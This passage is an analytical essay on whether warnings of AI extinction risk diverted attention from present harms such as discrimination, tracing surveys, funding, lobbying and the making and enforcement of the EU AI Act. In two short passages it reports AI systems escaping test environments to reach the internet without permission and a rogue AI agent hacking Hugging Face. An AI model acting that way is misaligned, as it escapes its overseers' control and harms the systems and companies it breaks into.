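As expected, the headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 supports the diversion claim, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. The larger third study did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the margin of error for the third study's result at about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. People in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

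*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far. Participants read a few headlines once, answered straight away and could rate every danger highly, whereas a minister with one slot for a bill has to choose. The experiments also did not measure lobbying, which can work without changing how much anyone cares about discrimination. An official may worry about biased software as much as ever and still spend the week preparing a summit on catastrophic risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

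Recent events in the United States are consistent with the experiments. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reported that public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 9 September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the surge coincided with a growing backlash over data centres, electricity bills and jobs. In a poll cited in *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress that November. The warnings evidently did not stop people worrying about their bills, though nobody can say how voters would have felt without the warnings.

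### Money and lawmakers' time

AlgorithmWatch complained in its 2025 position paper that longtermism and EA receive "outsized resources". The grant figures for the Future of Life Institute and the European AI & Society Fund show a large gap. But money was diverted from work on present harms only if it would otherwise have gone there, and Buterin or Moskovitz might never have given it to digital-rights groups. A better test is whether funders of that work cut back after the pause letter. At least one large funder, the Ford Foundation, did not. It gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, an increase from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. However, both grants are American, and the second came too soon after the letter to rule out a slower shift.

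Nicolas Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, compares official documents to see whether lawmakers' attention shifted. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports that American government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 did not mention societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. This shows that officials added extinction to their agenda, but not that they dropped other concerns. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between 2021 and 2023 gave them another reason to reconsider what AI might do.

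In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reject the claim that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not a neutral judgement. They point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They accept that the Bletchley summit emphasised existential risk, but think this natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits prioritise global warming over habitat loss. They concede that some diversion is possible. For example, someone worried about discrimination may want companies to clean biased training data, while someone worried about extinction may see little use in it.

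These American laws show that catastrophic risk did not take over the agenda. They don't show which bills on present harms lawmakers would have passed with more time, and they are weak evidence about Brussels. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament registered in 2023, up to mid-October. Two thirds were with companies and trade associations, up from 56 per cent in 2019–2022, while civil society's share fell from 13 per cent to about 10. If anyone displaced the digital-rights groups, it was mostly companies. However, the count does not separate digital-rights groups from AI risk groups or show what the meetings covered.

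A proper test would count hearings, questions and amendments on each kind of risk before and after March 2023, but neither Kayser-Bril nor Swoboda and colleagues provide one. The evidence on the media is just as limited. Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins's 2023 study of British headlines about ChatGPT as showing that alarmist coverage often matches existential themes. Showing that such coverage diverted attention from present harms would also require evidence that coverage of those harms shrank.

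### How the warnings could help AI companies

Kayser-Bril writes mainly about the AI industry's strategy, which he contrasts with the tobacco industry's. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them, and Meta and YouTube still use the method when people accuse them of designing addictive products. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives are doing something new by talking up future dangers so that present ones look small and only the technology's makers seem able to control it. He notes that executives who called for a moratorium in 2023 did not stop their own work.

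Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives saw the power of the "existential risk" narrative and "pushed ahead" than that they secretly agreed on a plan. This makes his claim easier to believe, since companies often exploit arguments that other people started. It also makes it less damaging to the AI risk groups, who could be sincere, and even right, while companies profit from their warnings. Kayser-Bril says the statement that von der Leyen repeated came from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, but the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised it.

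Swoboda and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the tobacco industry. Companies usually play down their products' dangers because fear leads to regulation, so exaggerating them would be a considerable risk. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on what the company hopes to gain.

Talk of extinction may help companies gain access to officials, who need to talk to the builders of a dangerous machine if only the builders understand it. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in November 2023 that the focus on existential risk was "useful to Big Tech firms too" because it created political access and let companies signal virtue through voluntary commitments, while distracting from present harms. This was one short passage near the end of a long investigation of corporate lobbying, and the Observatory did not say that AI risk groups had worked with the companies. The access may also have another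 explanation, since the Observatory's own figures show that Google and Microsoft met members of the Parliament far more often than others did in the years before extinction became a common topic.

Companies could also gain if governments accepted pledges in place of laws. Von der Leyen praised the American companies' "voluntary rules" seconds after she mentioned extinction, according to Kayser-Bril. Bender and Hanna were right to distrust such promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that companies were withdrawing from them. Whether the pledges prevented a law is much less clear, since the EU adopted the AI Act anyway.

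A third possible gain comes from strict laws. Suppose every developer of a powerful model had to pay €5 million for an outside audit. Google could easily afford this, but the sum would be almost a twentieth of the €105 million that the French company Mistral raised soon after its launch in 2023. Costly rules can therefore protect large companies from smaller competitors. In an open letter that year, 150 European companies complained similarly about "disproportionate compliance costs", though one of the letter's initiators, the former minister Cédric O, was an adviser to Mistral.

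But the largest companies did not lobby as if they wanted such protection. Google asked EU negotiators to reject a special tier of duties for the most capable models. Microsoft wanted duties for that tier only, which would have spared its smaller competitors. Anthropic fits the theory better. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for governments to vet the most advanced systems before release, a process Anthropic can afford, though the company may also believe that vetting is necessary.

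Finally, the warnings may work as advertising, because a product that could end civilisation sounds powerful and worth investing in. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues consider ChatGPT's success a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. They are probably right about the boom as a whole, but the warnings could still have a smaller effect on particular companies, especially one that sells itself as the safe choice.

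### What the AI risk groups demand

AI risk groups have proposed regulating the industry, which makes it unlikely that they want to protect it from regulation. The pause letter called for new regulators, outside audits and legal liability as well as a moratorium. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed. A ban would hurt the leading companies most, since they are closest to building superintelligence.

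Not every binding rule has that effect. In October 2023 the institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter in favour of AI licensing, meant to address present harms as well as future ones. Established companies often use licences to keep out competitors, so support for binding rules does not by itself refute the claim that talk of extinction helps the industry. Mistral raised a related worry in July 2026, after the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked it last of all the companies on safety. It told Axios that the index penalised open models, and warned against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. But the index also gave a failing grade to xAI, the company of Elon Musk, the institute's first big donor, and its reviewers flagged the industry's move into military work as an emerging present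 harm. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that the institute serves Musk or cares only about the distant future.

AI risk groups have also attacked Anthropic, the company that presents itself as the most worried about safety. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center's specific charges include that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

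The signatories include Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, along with the heads of the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI. Krueger, whose grants The Citizens had listed in 2023, also signed. So did Torres, who appears as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist", and Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, is a signatory at the other extreme. The signatories share a dislike of Anthropic but do not necessarily agree about extinction.

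The statement is strong evidence against treating AI risk groups and AI companies as one interest. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, sits on the board of the institute whose leaders signed it. Yet the statement's central accusation, that a company uses warnings about AI to attract money, is a version of the claim that talk of extinction helps the industry. The campaigners and their critics now agree that companies can profit from safety talk, but disagree about whether the danger is real. Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion, a record for a first sale of shares, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The statement was published only the day before, so it probably changed few investors' minds.

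Lawmakers have also started to propose binding laws based on the warnings. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that California had unveiled plans for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. If such plans pass, the theory that talk of extinction leads to voluntary pledges will look much weaker.

### Are the claims about AI's abilities hype?

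Bender and Hanna's case rests partly on their view that large language models cannot reason. In 2023 they compared the models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", after the toy that gives stock answers to any question. OpenAI had claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, but Bender and Hanna objected that nobody could check this because OpenAI kept the data secret.

That objection was fair at the time, but it doesn't apply to a problem nobody has ever solved, because no training data can contain the solution. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof is written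 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Claude has since shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*.

Bender may be right that Claude does not understand what it writes, but if a system without understanding can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, its lack of understanding is no longer a reason to expect it to be weak. This also weakens the claim that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms, because calling it a "distraction" means assuming that the danger is imaginary or very small. If the danger is real, an official who spends time on it is choosing between two serious problems.

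Her complaint about the term "AI" still holds. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes her as saying that it "does not refer to a coherent set of technologies". An AI system's proof of a theorem gives a city no reason to trust facial recognition software that is also sold as "AI". Mathematical proofs can also be checked exactly, unlike decisions about benefits claims.

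The proofs do not show that AI will cause extinction either. For that, a system would also have to pursue aims that conflict with ours, resist correction and obtain the means to do enormous harm, and people would have to fail to stop it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that AI systems had recently broken out of their test environments and reached the internet without permission. That report is more relevant to those conditions than any theorem, though it describes something far short of a system that nobody can switch off.

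## How did the criticism figure in the EU AI Act?

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly according to its use. Software that ranked job applicants or decided who received welfare counted as "high-risk", so its provider had to test it, document it and arrange human oversight. A chatbot with no fixed purpose fit no category. A large company could therefore license its language model to a small maker of recruitment software and leave that firm with almost all the legal duties. The main dispute over the next two years was whether the law should also bind the companies that build general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them.

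Technology companies wanted the Act to keep its focus on how AI is used. In March 2023 Microsoft asked the Commission for regulation focused on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. That November Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, compared AI models to the programming language C in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. He argued that nobody regulates C just because someone could write malware in it, and that governments should ban the malware instead. But unlike a programming language, a model has training data. It can pick up prejudices and private phone numbers from that data and pass them on to every product that uses it. A recruitment firm that licenses the model usually cannot inspect the data.

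### What the three camps asked for

In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to extend some high-risk duties to general-purpose AI. It left the details to the Commission and let developers avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their instructions.

Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) criticized this exception in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, an April brief from the AI Now Institute, an American research group. They compared the disclaimer to privacy notices, which rarely inform anyone. They wanted duties to start when a developer collects data, and a definition broad enough to cover the ordinary statistical models that allocate welfare benefits. They also warned against relying on a few standard tests, because a facial recognition system can score well overall and still do much worse on racial minorities.

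The signatories came from both sides of the dispute over AI risk. AlgorithmWatch signed, as did Müller and Spielkamp, who later co-wrote its position paper against longtermism, and Daniel Leufer of Access Now. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Krueger, and several people from the Centre for the Governance of AI and The Future Society also signed. Bender did not sign. Gebru, who had criticized the pause letter weeks earlier, agreed on a detailed legal position with people who feared human extinction.

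The Future of Life Institute did not sign either, but it soon asked for much the same. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) demanded duties for every provider of general-purpose AI and an end to the disclaimer. They cited AI's tendency to amplify discrimination and its possible use in making chemical and biological weapons. Unlike the AI Now group, they wanted the law to anticipate systems that act and plan for themselves, and they asked developers to check who their customers are.

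Digital-rights groups put more effort into the high-risk rules. More than a hundred civil society organisations objected when negotiators proposed letting companies decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk.

| Issue | Ethics scholars (AI Now brief) | Future of Life Institute | Digital-rights groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models to cover | All general-purpose AI, broadly defined | All general-purpose AI, with no separate class for foundation models | EDRi thought Parliament's "foundation model" category too narrow |
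| Ways for companies to exempt themselves | No disclaimers | No disclaimers | No self-exemption from high-risk rules |
| Main checks | Scrutiny throughout development, with civil society involved | Assessment by an outside body | Assessments of the effect on fundamental rights |

*Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Lisa Sophie Fenner's study of policy and campaign documents from civil society groups in Brussels, found that established digital-rights groups emphasised fundamental rights, while newer groups that specialised in AI emphasised existential risks. Fenner attributes the difference to institutional, organisational and financial factors. This gives some academic support to the critics' argument about money, although donors who want work on extinction will also look for groups that already care about it. Groups that disagreed about why general-purpose AI was dangerous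 still agreed on much of what the law should require.

### The deal of December 2023

In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classing systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Members of the Parliament registered 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month the Observatory counted. The milder text that Parliament adopted in June required developers of foundation models to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, but did not class the models as high-risk. The Observatory credits corporate lobbying for the change. The timing is consistent with that, though Axel Voss, a centre-right member, had his own objection that the original plan would cover many harmless activities.

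Industry and trade associations held 185 of the 277 meetings that the Observatory counted in the Parliament in 2023. Their share was even larger at the Commission, where they held 84 of senior officials' 97 meetings on AI. Civil society groups held twelve and academics held one. Even if AI risk groups had held all twelve civil society meetings, industry would have had seven times as many.

The strongest opposition then came from governments. According to Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Mistral had opened a Brussels lobbying office over the summer and put Cédric O, a former French minister, in charge of EU relations. The German company Aleph Alpha put similar pressure on Berlin. In November France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any binding regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

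Opponents of the three governments again used the same arguments, whatever their views on extinction risk from AI. An essay in Verfassungsblog (2023) argued that the plan would shift costs from the largest AI companies to thousands of small firms and public agencies. ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, made the same point about small businesses in its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*. AI4People, a European ethics group, called self-regulation a "ridiculous proposal" in Euronews (2023).

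Two weeks before the final talks, the Observatory and the Future of Life Institute both signed an open letter, published as Avaaz's *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act*. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe and a federation of public-sector unions also signed. The letter urged negotiators not to accept voluntary codes as sufficient for general-purpose models. It also demanded that every public body or company using high-risk AI first assess its effect on fundamental rights. A group that cared only about extinction had little reason to support the second demand. The letter's examples of harm included a Dutch system that wrongly registered more than 800 children with the police.

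Negotiators reached a deal that December after a session of about 36 hours. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

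Each camp got part of what it wanted. Ethics scholars got duties for developers, but for ordinary models these are mostly paperwork. The Future of Life Institute got compulsory testing of the most capable models, though the companies can do most of it themselves. Digital-rights groups got rights assessments for public bodies and some private uses, such as credit scoring, but not for every company.

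The Act's systemic-risk tier can cover present harms. The definition of systemic risk includes large-scale damage to fundamental rights, and an introductory passage lists discrimination and disinformation alongside weapons and loss of human control.

### Who used the criticism?

There are few public examples of people in the negotiations objecting to AI risk groups' funding or ideology. Legislators may have said more in the final talks, which were held in private. In late 2022 Politico reported, in a story retold by News.am, that some people feared the Future of Life Institute would distract attention from more pressing issues, and that its link to Musk could make lawmakers nervous. The story also described the institute as effective. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, called its staff "rather pragmatic" and thought they raised many good points but were sometimes too worried about technology.

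Opponents of the model rules relied much more on competitiveness. Cédric O argued that Parliament's text would in effect prohibit European language models, and the three governments wanted an AI industry of their own. Mensch's public attacks on the idea of AGI came after the deal. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he told the New York Times, as Fortune reported. PulseAugur's *Mistral AI CEO slams US rivals' 'fear marketing' on AI regulation* summarises a later interview in which he accused American competitors of using fear to entrench their dominance. Bender holds a similar view but wants strict rules, whereas Mensch wants light regulation.

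In January 2024, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, applied the criticism of longtermism directly to the Act. CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) claims that longtermists want "the opposite of an AI Act that establishes concrete rules". That is untrue of the Future of Life Institute, which had spent the previous summer asking for concrete rules. The article also criticizes longtermists for refusing to discount future effects the way economists normally do. This conflates two reasons for discounting. A longtermist can give a disaster less weight because it may never happen and still deny that a death matters less because it comes later.

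CEPS concluded that EU regulators "have not been swayed" by the alarm. Its corporate members included Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to the Observatory's later research, so anyone who doubts a group because of its funding would have reason to doubt CEPS too. None of these critics used the word TESCREAL, and Gebru and Torres published their full paper in April 2024, after Parliament had approved the Act.

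Two later accounts blame talk of extinction for opposite results. Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Commission's 2021 draft, says ChatGPT created time pressure and "apocalyptic scenarios" that pushed lawmakers into adding rules on general-purpose models too quickly. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* adds the pause letter to his explanation. Kayser-Bril instead suggests that the same talk weakened the law, noting that von der Leyen warned of extinction in September 2023 and pushed to water down much of the Act a few months later.

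Neither account fits the timeline well. Parliament was debating general-purpose AI by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the Council had agreed on rules for it months before the pause letter. The governments that later tried to weaken those rules talked about European industry. Warnings of extinction may have made lawmakers more willing to regulate powerful models, but they were at most one influence among several.

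### Discrimination and the Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which nearly 400 organisations helped draft. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with LobbyControl, describes their unequal roles. Companies that build models attended special workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Other participants mostly submitted written questions and voted on them, and could speak only if they had a slot. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers said that only minor changes were still possible.

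The second draft separated systemic risks, which providers had to assess, from additional risks, which they could choose to consider. Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved to the optional category, and the third draft moved it there in early 2025. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen to raise concerns. Meyer (2025) reported that lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the Commission would weaken the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration.

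The draft required companies to look for catastrophic dangers but made it optional to look for mass discrimination, which is the best evidence in the Act's history for the diversion claim. Because the draft listed the two kinds of harm separately, companies could argue for moving items between the lists. But Google and Microsoft asked for the change, and there is no sign that an AI risk group did. The Observatory's investigation even quotes Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI risk, and the Future of Life Institute's Uuk, who complained that the Commission was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech".

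The final Code, published in July 2025, restored part of what the third draft had removed. Providers must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether their model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and an appendix mentions discrimination. But providers make the first judgement about whether these other risks exist. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, had objected that the third draft let providers decide which risks were foreseeable, and the final text only partly meets her objection. Google and Microsoft signed the Code, while Meta refused.

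### Who enforces the rules?

The dispute extended to the staff of the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Bertuzzi wrote in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, a March 2026 commentary for the regulatory news service MLex, that many officials in the Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism. He argued that a risk agenda focused on catastrophe was gaining influence there and could affect how the Office regulates companies.

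The Commission does not appear to have replied to this publicly. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told a Polish member of the Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She was answering a question about whether the EU had enough expertise, and people with technical training can still have connections to EA.

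Such links could exist simply because, as in London, officials looking for specialists have to choose from a field that EA grants helped to build. Some of the pressure to hire specialists came from outside the Office. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, complained that the Office still had no head of AI safety and cited the American government's appointment of Christiano as a model. The first member of the safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the American think tank RAND, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Even so, the concern isn't unreasonable, because officials with similar training may notice the same dangers and overlook the same ones, whoever paid for the training.

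The Office's outside advisers have more mixed backgrounds. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has long worked on existential risk at Cambridge, chairs the Scientific Panel, which advises on general-purpose models, and Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, is vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh also signed the AI Now brief in 2023, so his work on existential risk does not show that he would ignore discrimination. The Advisory Forum, a separate body of companies and civil society groups, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two co-chairs in November 2026.

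Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models and request corrections. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that these powers arrived days after a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Euronews (2026) treated such incidents as the first test of the powers in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

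These questions fit Bertuzzi's prediction that the Office would concentrate on catastrophic risks. But an office with no EA links would probably also ask about an AI agent that had broken into another company. A better test of his claim would be how the Office responds to good evidence that a general-purpose model discriminates on a large scale.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

Most of the Act's protection against discrimination lies in its high-risk rules, which were due to take effect in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them. Parliament had backed the delay by 569 votes to 45 to allow time for guidance and technical standards to be ready, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* (2026). The rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028.

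The EU can therefore question OpenAI about a rogue agent today, while a rejected job applicant must wait another year for the Act's main safeguards. Critics of AI risk advocacy could fairly point to this as the imbalance they had warned about. But the delay had other backers, including Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, who had called for a pause to the high-risk rules, citing innovation. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported that talks on the amendment first collapsed over machinery and medical devices. Lawmakers were still addressing present harms, since the amendment also banned apps that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

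AI risk groups have concentrated on the rules that already apply. In an open letter in November 2026, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French group CeSIA asked EU leaders to fully enforce the duties on the most advanced models, with fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also wanted the EU to independently check companies' claims about their models. Martino Lena (2026) makes a related complaint in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that providers still partly decide what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing.

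The rights assessments that the Observatory and the Future of Life Institute jointly demanded in 2023 also will not become compulsory until December 2027. The Commission has published a draft form for them and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.
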